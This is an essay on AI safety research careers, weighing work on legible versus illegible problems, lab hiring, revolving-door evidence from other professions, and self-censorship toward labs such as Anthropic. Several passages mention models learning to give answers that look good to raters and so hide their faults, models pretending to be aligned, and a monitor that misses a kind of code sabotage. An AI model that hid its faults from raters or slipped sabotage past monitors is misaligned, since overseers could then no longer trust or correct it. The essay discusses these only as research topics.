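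Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy one, while it looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy without a solution. His argument needs three premises:

- Leaders will hold back a powerful AI as long as a problem they understand looks unsolved.
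- Some serious problems are ones they don't understand, and these won't hold anything back.
- People need time to solve those problems before deployment.

Solving a legible problem therefore uses up time that the illegible ones need. Dai concludes that such work has low or even negative value for preventing a catastrophe, much like work that makes AI more capable.

One of his examples of a legible problem is a model that helps terrorists build bioweapons on demand. Suppose a lab finds that its new model does this and delays the release. An outsider then publishes a filter that reliably blocks this help, and the lab releases the model three months earlier than it would have without the filter.

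One example of an illegible problem comes from *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025), a list of risks Dai has tried to explain over the years. AI might give some people enormous power, for instance over future space colonies, and that power might corrupt their values or reveal that those values were always bad. A perfectly obedient model could bring this about. It would pass the bioweapons test and any test for deception, so nobody at the lab would have a failed test to show the chief executive. Because of the filter, people have three months less to think about this problem.

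Dai thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution. He traced the idea to feeling bad, without knowing why, when Carlsmith joined Anthropic, even though he had long wanted more philosophers in the field. A commenter pointed out that Carlsmith could explain illegible problems to Anthropic's staff from the inside, and Dai agreed.

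John Wentworth thinks progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and this worries him more than the chance that it makes people overconfident. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. One way RLHF could do this is by teaching the model to give answers that look good to raters, which would hide its faults from them.

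Wentworth is also suspicious of any argument against doing something good on the grounds that other people will respond badly. Dai replied that the usual argument against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable AI does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

### What if leaders don't wait?

Several commenters doubted that leaders would hold back a system over safety concerns. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make leaders deploy a system even if someone had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

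Dai responded by restricting the argument to problems that would delay a release. The narrower argument is still valid, but it may apply to few problems. The Grok case is weak evidence about the future, because a chatbot that insults people is far less dangerous than the systems Dai has in mind, and leaders might be more careful with those.

Suppose, for illustration, that the problems the labs recognise need 400 researcher-years of work. The labs have 60 people working on them, and 40 outsiders could work either on these problems or on ones the labs don't recognise.

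| Outsiders on recognised problems | If deployment waits for solutions | If deployment comes after 4 years regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 years; no work on unrecognised problems | Recognised problems solved; no work on the others |
| 20 | 5 years; 100 researcher-years on unrecognised problems | Recognised problems 20% short; 80 researcher-years on the others |
| 0 | 6.7 years; 267 researcher-years on unrecognised problems | Recognised problems 40% short; 160 researcher-years on the others |

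If a lab's leaders wait until the recognised problems are solved before releasing a model, moving 20 outsiders off those problems delays the release by a year, but every problem still gets solved. If they don't wait, the lab releases the model with a fifth of that work undone, perhaps including the bioweapons filter.

Carlsmith's work at Anthropic is a real case where a lab seems unlikely to wait for a problem to be solved. One commenter took that work to include the model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave, and thought it extremely unlikely that any lab would slow down because its spec was mediocre. On this view, dangerous AI would arrive just as fast without Carlsmith, but with a worse spec, so improving the spec is a clear gain even though everyone at the lab recognises the problem.

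Research on a recognised problem can also delay deployment. Another commenter observed that if attacks on a model's safeguards keep succeeding and defences keep failing, the results support more cautious policy. Ruta's finding that her monitor misses a type of sabotage is one such result. If leaders do wait for solutions, her finding gives them a reason to wait longer, and Dai's argument would count against her work only if she went on to fix the monitor. The argument is therefore stronger against building safeguards than against testing them.

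### Recognised by whom, and when?

Dai says that legibility is a spectrum and that he has simplified it. It also depends on the audience. The researchers who might hire Ruta understand why it is hard to catch a model sabotaging code, but their chief executive may not, and a legislator probably doesn't.

One commenter thought this explained much of the disagreement. Dai treats practical safety work in general as legible and directs people towards philosophical questions. Many practical researchers believe that executives and policymakers still don't understand many of the practical problems either. If they are right, a project can be a good audition and still concern a problem that no leader would delay a release for. Working on the problem might even help leaders notice it, since a clear demonstration is easier to grasp than an abstract warning.

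Researchers can also work on problems they expect labs to recognise later. The same commenter cited a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who chooses his research by imagining a lab about to deploy AI powerful enough to transform society and asking what work done now would improve its safety plan. Redwood's early work on AI control fits this approach. This strategy means working on a problem before there are jobs in it, so it suits people with secure funding better than fellows. Dai is more pessimistic than Shlegeris seems to be about how much leaders will understand by the time such AI is ready to deploy, especially about philosophical problems.

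Waiting has advantages too. A commenter argued that work on a danger is most valuable just before AI becomes capable of it, when researchers can produce the failure in a real model and test remedies. By then the danger will probably be legible. Dai's comparison assumed that legible and illegible problems were equally tractable, but the same experiment often makes a problem both legible and tractable. This objection seems weak for problems that never produce a failed test, such as the corrupting effects of power, but strong for most of what safety researchers study.

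Some illegible problems also have legible ones as prerequisites. Researchers who align today's models gain knowledge and skills that they will need to align much more capable ones. Dai attributes this argument to Paul Christiano, one of the people behind RLHF, and would ask him whether there are less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". He was unsure whether RLHF had sped up AI unnecessarily, but thought someone else would soon have developed it. He also thought the field did much more safety research once ChatGPT had drawn attention to AI.

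### The case for the pull

The Google DeepMind employee who defended MATS fellows' career preferences in 2024 argued that whoever builds human-level AI needs a world-class alignment team. He said some alignment work requires direct access to frontier models, and he thought labs trained beginners well. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, Chughtai similarly argues that labs don't have enough people for many of their safety projects, so each recruit lets them do more. Every lab can benefit if the results are published, and even unpublished work may make a lab's own models safer.

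MATS argued in the same 2024 discussion that a stronger pool of applicants leads labs to hire more safety researchers overall. It also wanted those researchers to be more experienced and more concerned about AI risk. Senior lab staff who mentor at MATS can watch a fellow for up to six and a half months before deciding whether to hire her, which should help them judge her experience and her concern about risk. But MATS worried that well-intentioned recruits might change their values at a lab or find it hard to warn others about dangers, and it planned a workshop on safety culture for them.

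If all this is right, the hope of a job is useful because it gets outsiders to learn what labs need before any lab pays them. But this argument applies mostly to the people labs hire, who are a minority of those they influence. In a 2025 interview with Nanda, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours said he had mentored about 50 people in four years and thought seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies. Several others had important government or regulatory roles. Most of the people who learned research from this lab team leader seem to be using the training outside those companies, so its value depends on how useful it is there.

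The argument about access to models is also stronger for some topics than others. Kidd said that outsiders do excellent interpretability research on models behind the frontier. He thought researchers would need newer models for some oversight and control work, such as studying when a weaker model can no longer supervise a stronger one. An interpretability researcher therefore has less reason to join a lab for access to its models than someone who studies oversight.

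### The case against lab careers

An online essay advises every software engineer considering a frontier lab not to join. Its central premise is that most safety work at labs enables or excuses building more powerful systems and leaves the hard problems of alignment unsolved. For example, RLHF helped make chatbots marketable, and developers can use a test for dangerous capabilities as a target for improving their product. The essay credits labs with landmark research, including work on models that pretend to be aligned, but considers it too little and too late compared with the effort that goes into capabilities.

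Confidentiality could also waste some of the safety work done inside labs. A lab researcher who discovers something important about alignment may have signed an agreement that stops her from taking it to another company, whereas an outsider can publish it for everyone. The essay is also sceptical of joining a lab in order to warn the public later. Someone who tried this would need to be senior enough to see the danger, would need evidence that outsiders could understand, and would probably get only one chance.

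It contradicts the Google DeepMind employee about training. It argues that labs set such a high bar that anyone they hire for machine-learning research can already do good research elsewhere, and that their chaotic teams offer little direct mentorship. Neither side gives any data. Comparing fellows who had similar references but went to either labs or nonprofits, two or three years later, would be a reasonable start.

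The essay persuades only readers who share its pessimism about what labs can achieve. One reader replied that if a lab can make real progress on aligning very capable systems, the benefits of joining its alignment team far outweigh any harm from speeding up AI. The reader also thought that most people who take the risk of extinction seriously reject the essay's assumptions. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* takes the middle position that "it's complicated" and depends on the role, the company and the person. Its 2024 update expressed more concern about lab jobs than the 2023 original.

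Someone who accepts the whole essay could still keep doing research that labs recognise. The alternatives it recommends include METR, Apollo and Redwood, and much of their work would be familiar to a lab's safety team.

### Would someone else do the work?

If a lab has a fixed number of places, hiring one researcher means turning down the runner-up, who stays outside. The hire mostly changes which of the two works at the lab, so it hardly matters whether lab work is more valuable than outside work. If the lab would otherwise have left the place empty, the hire moves a researcher from outside work to lab work, and the disagreement about the value of lab work matters a great deal.

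In 2024, MATS thought labs were unlikely to keep hiring, because each extra researcher adds less to a large team. But in early 2026 Kidd described rapid growth and a shortage of strong applicants, which suggests that good candidates are currently hard to replace. They may become easier to replace, since by Kidd's figures MATS applications are growing faster (40% to 70% a year) than the field (about 25%).

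Replaceability also matters for projects. Suppose each year of having a monitoring result would be as valuable to the field as each year of having an answer to Ruta's original question. If someone else would publish the monitoring result three months after her, doing it herself gains the field 0.25 years. If nobody else would answer the original question for another four years, and she has a 10% chance of answering it, trying gains an expected 0.4 years. At a 5% chance, the expected gain is 0.2 years, and she should work on monitoring. As more people work on monitoring, the three-month gap shrinks and the case for joining them weakens.

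### Do labs use what outsiders find?

Labs took up control research from Redwood, and Google DeepMind cited outside results when it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Both involved methods the labs could apply to work they already wanted to do. Labs might be less interested in an answer to a philosophical question.

A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* argued that labs wouldn't use a solution to metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true) even if someone gave them one, because markets select only the alignment research that makes a product sell. Another commenter replied that lab leaders would certainly accept a way to stop AI from killing or sidelining all of humanity, because they would be among the victims. Both may be right, since a lab could quickly adopt a better monitor and still ignore a well-supported argument that its models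 deserve moral consideration.

If labs use outside results, an outsider can make their models safer without joining, which somewhat weakens the argument that joining is a short route to impact. It also strengthens Dai's worry, because the outsider's solutions can then lead labs to deploy sooner. If labs ignore outside results, an outsider's work on a recognised problem does little good or harm beyond training the outsider, and the case for joining a lab is strongest.

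### How many problems are the labs missing?

Dai's list has at least ten entries, though several concern strategy, such as how hard it is to win a race to build AI while being careful about safety. He says some of the problems on his list have become more legible over the years, but many important groups still don't understand some of the others.

A sceptical commenter divided the problems on the list into those that were already legible and compelling, and esoteric ones that could wait until someone had built an aligned AI. The commenter had noticed few problems moving from the esoteric group to the compelling one, and argued that the longer a problem goes without a clear story of how it leads to catastrophe, the more likely it is to be "terminally illegible", meaning that leaving it unsolved wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

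That inference is only as good as the effort people have made to find such a story. Dai could think of few examples when a reader asked who outside MIRI's circle had made progress on his problems. The lack of a story after ten years is much weaker evidence if a problem was neglected than if people worked on it, and the sceptic sensibly proposed recording how many hours researchers spend looking for a catastrophe story for each problem.

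The same commenter asked which of Dai's problems had to be solved before advanced AI, suggesting that people could work out most of the philosophy afterwards if the AI is corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it. Dai replied by pointing to his concern that human morality is often a product of status games, which means the people correcting the AI could make things worse. Kidd gave a reason to do some groundwork anyway. AI systems might do decades of research in a short time, and they would have more to build on if people had already started.

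For some problems, a few more years would make little difference. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks at least one risk other than an AI takeover will probably remain unacceptably high without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. For instance, protecting the welfare of AI systems may require a good understanding of consciousness, which would take longer than the 6.7 years in the table's best case. An outsider who agrees with Dai should spend less time on solving such a problem and more on explaining it to people who could order a pause. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he suggests that it might be even more effective to convince leaders that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see.

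### Dividing the effort

Suppose work on each kind of problem has diminishing returns, so that four times as many people achieve twice as much. Suppose also that the labs' 60 researchers stay on recognised problems and the 40 outsiders can choose. The best way to divide the outsiders then depends on how much a team of a given size would achieve on unrecognised problems compared with recognised ones, after allowing for the chance that the problems aren't real or that nobody can solve them.

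| Value of unrecognised work, relative to recognised | Outsiders who should do it |
|---|---|
| Equal | All 40 |
| Half | 20 |
| A quarter | 6 |

Even someone quite sceptical of Dai's argument would want about six of the 40 outsiders to work on unrecognised problems, because the labs already cover the recognised ones. This estimate does not include any effect on the date of deployment. If leaders do wait for solutions before deploying, more outsiders should switch to unrecognised problems.

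For comparison, 11% of the winter 2023-24 MATS cohort worked on agent foundations or formal verification, the equivalent of four or five of the 40. Leaders may understand some of those problems, and MATS is only one programme. But if 11% is typical of outside research, that share is about right only if unrecognised work is worth roughly a fifth as much as recognised work.

The calculation also treats researchers as interchangeable. Kidd wants the field to pursue a variety of approaches, but he thinks it would be counterproductive for a strong Iterator to abandon an established agenda to look for a new paradigm. He expects new ideas to come mostly from experienced researchers and from experts in other subjects. For a newcomer who is good at running experiments, the work that impresses a lab may also be the most useful work she can do. If so, the field loses little when she chooses that work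 in the hope of a job.

Ruta is a harder case because she has an unusual question and a mathematics degree, but not the experience Kidd has in mind. Four months working on monitors might be a sensible apprenticeship, provided she goes back to her question afterwards.

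## What happens in other professions when people judge a possible future employer?

Nobody has measured how often the prospect of a lab job leads safety researchers to soften a finding, as Ruta may have done when she moved her comparison with her mentor's lab to an appendix. Economists have measured something similar among patent examiners, financial analysts and government lawyers, who often go on to work for organisations they have judged or opposed. Economists call this the revolving door.

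The prospect of a job could influence someone's judgments in two ways. She might go easy on a possible employer to please it, or she might judge more accurately or aggressively to show her skill.

### Patent examiners

An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office decides whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover. Most inventors apply through law firms, which like to hire former examiners and pay them considerably more than the office does. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who handled them and the firms those examiners later joined.

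Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners were unusually generous to the firms that later hired them. After adjusting for each examiner's general generosity and the quality of each firm's applications, they estimated that this raised the grant rate by about 8.5 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 63%. Simpler comparisons gave gaps of up to 11.9 points. The patent office distributes applications almost at random within each technical speciality, so examiners could hardly have picked out their future employers' easiest ones.

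The gap averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. It shouldn't depend on the job market if examiners approved a firm's applications, and later joined the firm, only because they honestly thought well of it. Examiners also favoured other firms in the same postcode as their future employer, by about 5 points. Examiners who later left the patent office granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Those who stayed showed no such pattern.

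The favoured patents seem to have been worse, since they received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents. Yet patents the same examiners granted to other firms received 6–9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to conclude much from this second difference. Their method can't establish whether the hope of a private job makes examiners work harder in general, so it can't establish whether the revolving door does more harm than good.

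### Credit analysts and share analysts

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left these agencies for firms they had rated. They compared the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms to distinguish favouritism from good news, which should improve all of a firm's ratings. Before they moved, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of other firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation.

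This comparison includes only analysts who got a job at a firm they had rated, so the result could be a selection effect. Firms may recruit analysts who already have an unusually high opinion of them.

Share analysts forecast companies' earnings and advise investors whether to buy. Lourie (2019), in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, found bias in the earnings forecasts, price targets and recommendations that analysts issued in the year before they joined a company they covered. According to *It's Showtime*, which summarises an earlier draft of his paper, they set higher price targets for the future employer than other analysts did, wrote more reports about it and were gloomier about its competitors. That draft covered 299 analysts, most of whom changed their behaviour in their last year, according to a press account, *Regulators Fail to Police Conflicts of Interest Among Wall Street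 Analysts*.

The analysts' pessimism about competitors suggests that they weren't just becoming more optimistic in general. But an analyst who sincerely came to prefer one company might write the same reports and then apply for a job there. Lourie's evidence is therefore weaker than that of the patent study, where it was possible to check whether favouritism rose and fell with hiring.

### Government lawyers

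The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sues companies that misstate their accounts. Many of its trial lawyers later join private law firms, some of which defend such companies. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 cases between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms.

They measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. In cases with damages, lawyers who left for private firms won larger amounts than their colleagues, but otherwise they did about as well. The results were clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of this specialisation, rather than the 50th, was associated with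 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. Such firms presumably want lawyers who are good at contesting cases.

The best lawyers may simply win more cases and get better job offers, though deHaan and colleagues adjusted for education and experience. A more serious weakness is that the SEC doesn't release data on people it investigated but never charged, so a lawyer could have done someone a favour by dropping the case before it entered the dataset. Lawyers who joined firms with many former SEC staff, where contacts may count for more, also showed signs of leniency on some measures.

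Newer evidence from the same agency points the other way. US law restricts senior federal employees' contact with their old agency for a year after they leave, but only if their salary was above a threshold. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) used records on 22 million federal employees and found unusually many just below the threshold at 35 agencies. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended. Some officials were evidently willing to give up pay to protect their future job options before they had any outside offer.

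In *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, the same economists reported that attorneys above the threshold increased their enforcement activity when the restriction reached the SEC and reduced their outside options. This comparison can detect a change in behaviour better than one between people who left and people who stayed, because the restriction changed the job prospects of lawyers still in office. Some of the other estimates are less stable. In July 2023 the economists calculated that 31% of staff at the affected agencies responded to the threshold and gave up $11,000 each. By October the figures were 49% and $6,400.

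Both SEC results could be right, since lawyers who hope to leave might start fewer cases but fight harder in those they start. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that senior regulators who move between government and business enforce more strictly than their peers. But this study also compares different people, and the regulators businesses want to hire may already have been stricter or more capable.

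### Accuracy at Moody's

*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) provides the best evidence that the hope of a job can improve someone's judgment. Kempf studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and the 24,406 ratings they gave to securities backed by mortgages and other debts from 2000 to 2009. Of these analysts, 27% later joined prestigious investment banks that sell such securities.

A separate team at Moody's corrects ratings after a security is released, so Kempf could measure an analyst's accuracy by the size of those corrections. She compared analysts who rated similar products at the same time. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than average was 5.5 percentage points, or 78%, more likely to join one of the banks.

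Banks might be picking the best analysts, so to separate effort from ability, Kempf looked at how the same analyst's accuracy changed with her chance of a bank job, for example when demand for bankers suddenly rose. A one standard deviation increase in that chance improved accuracy by 38–44%. However, rating one bank's deals optimistically also improved an analyst's chance of a job at that bank, though not her chances overall.

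Because Kempf compared analysts at a single agency, she couldn't detect leniency that they all shared. In her 2017 draft, the average rating moved by 2.7 notches within three years on a 21-point scale, so an analyst could be much more accurate than her colleagues and still be badly wrong. A study comparing AI safety researchers who want lab jobs with those who don't would likewise miss any leniency toward the labs that the whole field shared.

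### When does each motive win?

*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) points out that results vary by agency. Kempf noticed that they also depend on whom a study includes. Studies of people who joined an organisation they had judged tend to find evidence of favours, while studies of everyone who left for a private employer tend to find evidence of skill. Of the 66 analysts in her sample who joined banks, only 14 had rated their new employer's securities in their last year at Moody's, so accuracy usually helped analysts more than flattery.

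The number of employers therefore matters. Suppose a harsh but sound judgment shows skill, raising someone's chance of an offer from every employer in her field by 2 percentage points. It also offends the employer she judged, which lowers her chance there by 5 points. If the field has ten employers, she gains 10 × 2 − 5 = 15 points, or 0.15 extra offers on average. If it has only two, she loses 1 point (2 × 2 − 5 = −1) and would do slightly better to keep quiet.

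What the employer wants from a new hire also matters. *When Public Information Goes Private* (2025) tracked share analysts who left their brokerages between 2007 and 2016. Those who joined investment funds had forecast at least as accurately as their peers, while those who joined ordinary companies had been less accurate. A fund loses money if its analysts are wrong, whereas a company that hires an analyst to deal with its investors may care more about how she presents the company. Weaker analysts may also take those company jobs because funds don't want them.

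Employers can reward both accuracy and agreeableness. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter found in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. Analysts who were accurate without being too negative were about twice as likely to be promoted. These analysts were staying at Moody's, so some of the pressure to be agreeable came from their current employer.

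Favouring a possible employer is also safer when nobody checks the decision. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that supervisors at the patent office mostly rubber-stamp junior examiners' decisions, while a second team at Moody's reviews the analysts' ratings. In a simulation by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, doubling the chance that a lenient regulator gets caught and reprimanded halved leniency but cut the number of people willing to do the job by 4.1%. Extending the one-year restriction on leavers to two years reduced leniency by only 0.5%.

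Checks for corrupt deals won't catch most favours done for a possible future employer, because these favours don't require a deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that people can learn what an employer rewards from its past behaviour and the norms of the industry. Such favours leave no evidence for a whistleblower to reveal.

### Which of these conditions hold in AI safety?

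AI safety has so few frontier labs that a fellow in Berkeley can name her likely lab employers on her first day, while a patent examiner may not know which of several dozen firms will be hiring when she leaves. If the invented numbers above applied to three labs, the fellow would gain only 0.01 offers by criticising one of them. If her result embarrassed all three, perhaps because they rely on the same safeguard, she would lose 0.09. But if seven nonprofits would also think better of her for it, she would gain 0.05. Outside employers such as METR can therefore make honest criticism worthwhile even for someone who would prefer to work at a lab.

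Outside researchers also have no formal duty to judge anyone. An examiner has to decide on the application she receives, but a safety researcher who suspects that a lab's safeguard is weak can study something else. Her leniency would then take the form of a paper she never wrote, which would be missing from the record as some cases may be from the SEC dataset. Most of the measured effects come from people who had to make a decision, so the effects don't capture this kind of leniency, which could be the main kind in AI safety. They apply more directly to an evaluator who has agreed to test a particular model and must report something.

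Publication helps, because other people can find the mistakes in a paper and an employer can see who was right. This works well for an experiment on an open model, which anyone can rerun, but less well for claims about a lab's internal monitoring, which outsiders can't inspect, or about systems that don't exist yet. Moody's could correct a bad rating within three years, but an opinion about whether a future model will be safe may have no comparable correction.

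It is harder to establish what the labs want. A lab may say that it values criticism, and its safety team has good reason to, since someone who can break a safeguard is useful to the people who build the next one. This resembles the law firms' hiring of the SEC's tougher lawyers. But a safety team that welcomes proof that a method fails may still hesitate to hire someone who has accused the company of recklessness. The promotions at Moody's suggest that a lab's hiring is better evidence of what it wants than its statements are, and that the useful comparison is between critics and equally able people who kept quiet.

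The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI safety research. Tabakovic and Wollmann put a junior patent examiner's pay at roughly $75,000 to $104,000, and a patent lawyer's starting pay at up to $160,000. The gap between a MATS stipend and a lab salary is proportionally much larger. A larger reward could strengthen both motives, so we can't infer from the larger gap which would be stronger.

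The best methods from other professions can also be used to study AI safety research. Some safety papers test models from several labs, so a study could compare how authors treat their future employer and other labs, as has been done with examiners and firms. Researchers could collect papers by people who later joined a lab, remove the names of the models, and ask readers to rate how severely the text describes similar failures. If authors are gentler about their future employer's models, and the gap widens when that lab is hiring, sincere admiration would be a less likely explanation. The comparison would still miss any model that an author decided not to test.

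## Does the hope of a lab job soften criticism of the labs?

When Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, he worried that so much safety talent gathering there was "messing with people's willingness to speak out against Anthropic in particular". He called this a real concern, along with groupthink and unhealthy status dynamics, and said he was mostly just accepting it by joining. He didn't explain how the effect works. People might keep quiet because they hope to join Anthropic, or because their friends already have.

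Other critics make the claim more forcefully, and they mostly blame friendships with people at the labs. In an online discussion among effective altruists in early 2025, a campaigner for a pause in AI development wrote that so many of them worked at Anthropic that the movement shielded the company from scrutiny. When another participant pointed to a recent post criticising the company, the campaigner replied that a post with "maybe" in its title hardly counted as scrutiny, and that people should be protesting. They were partly disagreeing about how much criticism Anthropic deserves, since anyone who considers its leaders villains, as the campaigner did, will find the lack of harsher criticism on a polite forum suspicious.

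In another thread, a critic described the movement's AI safety work as a talent programme for Anthropic, and thought young members feared seeming unsophisticated if they disagreed with the prevailing view. This is closer to the audition claim, but the fear is of losing peers' respect, not a job offer. None of these critics gave any data.

### Why a fair critic might keep quiet

The economist Stephen Morris showed in *Political Correctness* (2001) how an honest adviser can come to withhold true advice. In his example, a social scientist advises a policymaker on affirmative action. Some advisers want what the policymaker wants, while others are racists who would oppose the policy whatever the evidence. The policymaker can't tell them apart, so advice against the policy makes any adviser seem more likely to be racist. An honest adviser who concludes that the policy is a mistake may recommend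 it anyway, so that the policymaker will listen to her next time. If she cares enough about being believed in future, the policymaker learns nothing from her advice.

A lab could have the same difficulty with its critics. In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 outside researchers each examine a different decision by a lab, and 30% of the lab's decisions are reckless. Eighty of the researchers are fair and accuse the lab of recklessness over exactly those decisions. The other 20 are hostile and always accuse it. The lab hears 24 accusations from fair researchers and 20 from hostile ones, so an accuser has a 55% chance of being fair, compared with 80% for a researcher chosen at random.

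| Fair researchers who speak up when they have grounds | Chance that an accuser is fair | The same chance if the lab confirms the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55% | 80% |
| Half | 38% | 67% |
| One in ten | 11% | 29% |

Suppose the lab hires only people it thinks are at least 70% likely to be fair. If every fair researcher speaks up, an accuser can still get a job, provided the lab can confirm what she found. If half of them keep quiet, hostile critics make up a larger share of accusers, so the lab will think she is less than 70% likely to be fair even if it confirms her accusation. Each fair researcher who stays silent therefore makes speaking up more damaging to the next one's job prospects.

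In this example, silence always looks better than criticism because only fair researchers are ever silent. The example is too pessimistic because it leaves out ability. A researcher who finds a real flaw also shows that she is good at finding flaws, just as the SEC lawyers who won larger damages presumably showed that they were good at trials.

Labs have some reason to care whether an applicant is hostile. In the early-2025 discussion, one participant thought the main benefit of having safety-minded people at a lab would be a single well-placed whistleblower. The campaigner answered that something close to espionage might be the best reason to work at one, though there were better ways to get the information. A lab would want to know whether an applicant thinks this way before giving her access to its secrets, and her public writing is one of the few places it could find out. It is unclear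 whether labs do look there, and applicants may well overestimate the chance that they do.

The adviser in Morris's model wants only to be listened to, not to get a job. A professor who advises a lab but would never work there might soften her criticism for the same reason. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect some silence, but it doesn't show that hiring is the cause.

Researchers can also feel pressure to be too harsh on the labs. Another participant in the discussion wrote that people without a view of their own on whether technical safety work helps shouldn't trust anyone who works at a leading lab, "or want[s] to", on the question. A researcher who finds that Anthropic's safeguards work well might play the result down so that sceptics don't take her for a job-seeker. Whether she is too kind or too harsh depends on whether she cares more about the lab's opinion of her or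 the sceptics'.

### Other reasons for silence

A forum member described asking several Anthropic employees at a happy hour why an early investor believed the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI. Some said it had never been an explicit commitment. The group agreed that the investor's belief was a bit weird, and the forum member later regretted letting the subject drop. Nothing in the story suggests that this person wanted a job at Anthropic, and it is awkward to press people at a party about whether their employer broke a promise.

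Some former lab employees have legal reasons to keep quiet. According to a critique of Anthropic from late 2025, the company put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed off only after OpenAI was criticized for a similar practice. Such clauses don't bind applicants. Outsiders are more likely to worry about losing access to a lab's models, and those who rely on its free credits have that reason for caution even if they never want to work there.

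Public abuse is another deterrent. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of attacks on former lab employees, organisations and public figures who warn about AI. They include long social media threads "exposing" individuals and tabloid articles that may have been planted. He argues that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying the attacks. People who keep quiet for fear of such attacks may do so about every lab, including those they would never join.

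Many people refrain from denouncing Anthropic because they think it does more good than harm. Carlsmith tentatively thought the world is better off with Anthropic than without it, although he was less sure than he would have liked. A fellow who agrees with him isn't censoring herself when she doesn't denounce the company. She may agree partly because she wants to work there, but that wish may also have shaped her views on which research matters.

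A researcher's worry about her job prospects should fade when she gets a permanent university post or gives up on joining a lab, whereas her friendships and her fear of abuse would remain. Worry about jobs should also soften her criticism only of the labs she might join. A researcher who is hard on xAI and gentle on Anthropic could be thinking of her career, though she may also have more friends at Anthropic or a higher opinion of it.

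Anonymous criticism is weaker evidence of concern about lab jobs than it might seem. In 2023, a group using the pen name Omega published long critiques of Redwood Research and of Conjecture, a London AI start-up. Its members presumably hid their names because they were worried about something. But neither target was a frontier lab, and in a small field where the same people referee, fund and hire each other, they could have had many reasons to avoid making enemies.

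No survey of safety researchers seems to have asked whether they censor themselves for the sake of a lab job. Too many would probably deny it if asked directly, but a list experiment could measure it without anyone having to admit it. Half the respondents would say how many of four harmless statements are true of them, without saying which. The other half would get the same four and a fifth: "I have toned down criticism of a company I might want to work for." If the averages were 1.7 and 2.0, that would suggest about 30% of people had toned down their criticism. With 500 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be around 12 percentage points, so the experiment could detect self-censorship only if it were common.

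### People who did speak out

Effective altruists published at least two long, signed attacks on Anthropic in 2025, in a forum where the company supposedly escapes scrutiny. One accused its leaders of breaking promises, quietly weakening safety commitments and lobbying against regulation. It also asked Anthropic's employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. The other argued that the company's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists" since their time at OpenAI, where several scaled up the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

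These critiques show that some people in the movement do criticise Anthropic, but they are weak evidence about job-seekers, because neither writer sounds like one. The piece about broken promises was meant to make potential recruits reconsider, and the piece about the founders was meant to prompt more discussion of how safety researchers had sped up AI by working at labs. The second writer also noticed that many writers on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, publicly supported safety work at Anthropic, while others raised worries about its model releases in side conversations. If that is right, there is more criticism in private than in public, though this doesn't show why.

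A much larger group went public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and called on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organised it. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarises the organisers' three charges:

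- Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Frank (2026) reported in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories five days later in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

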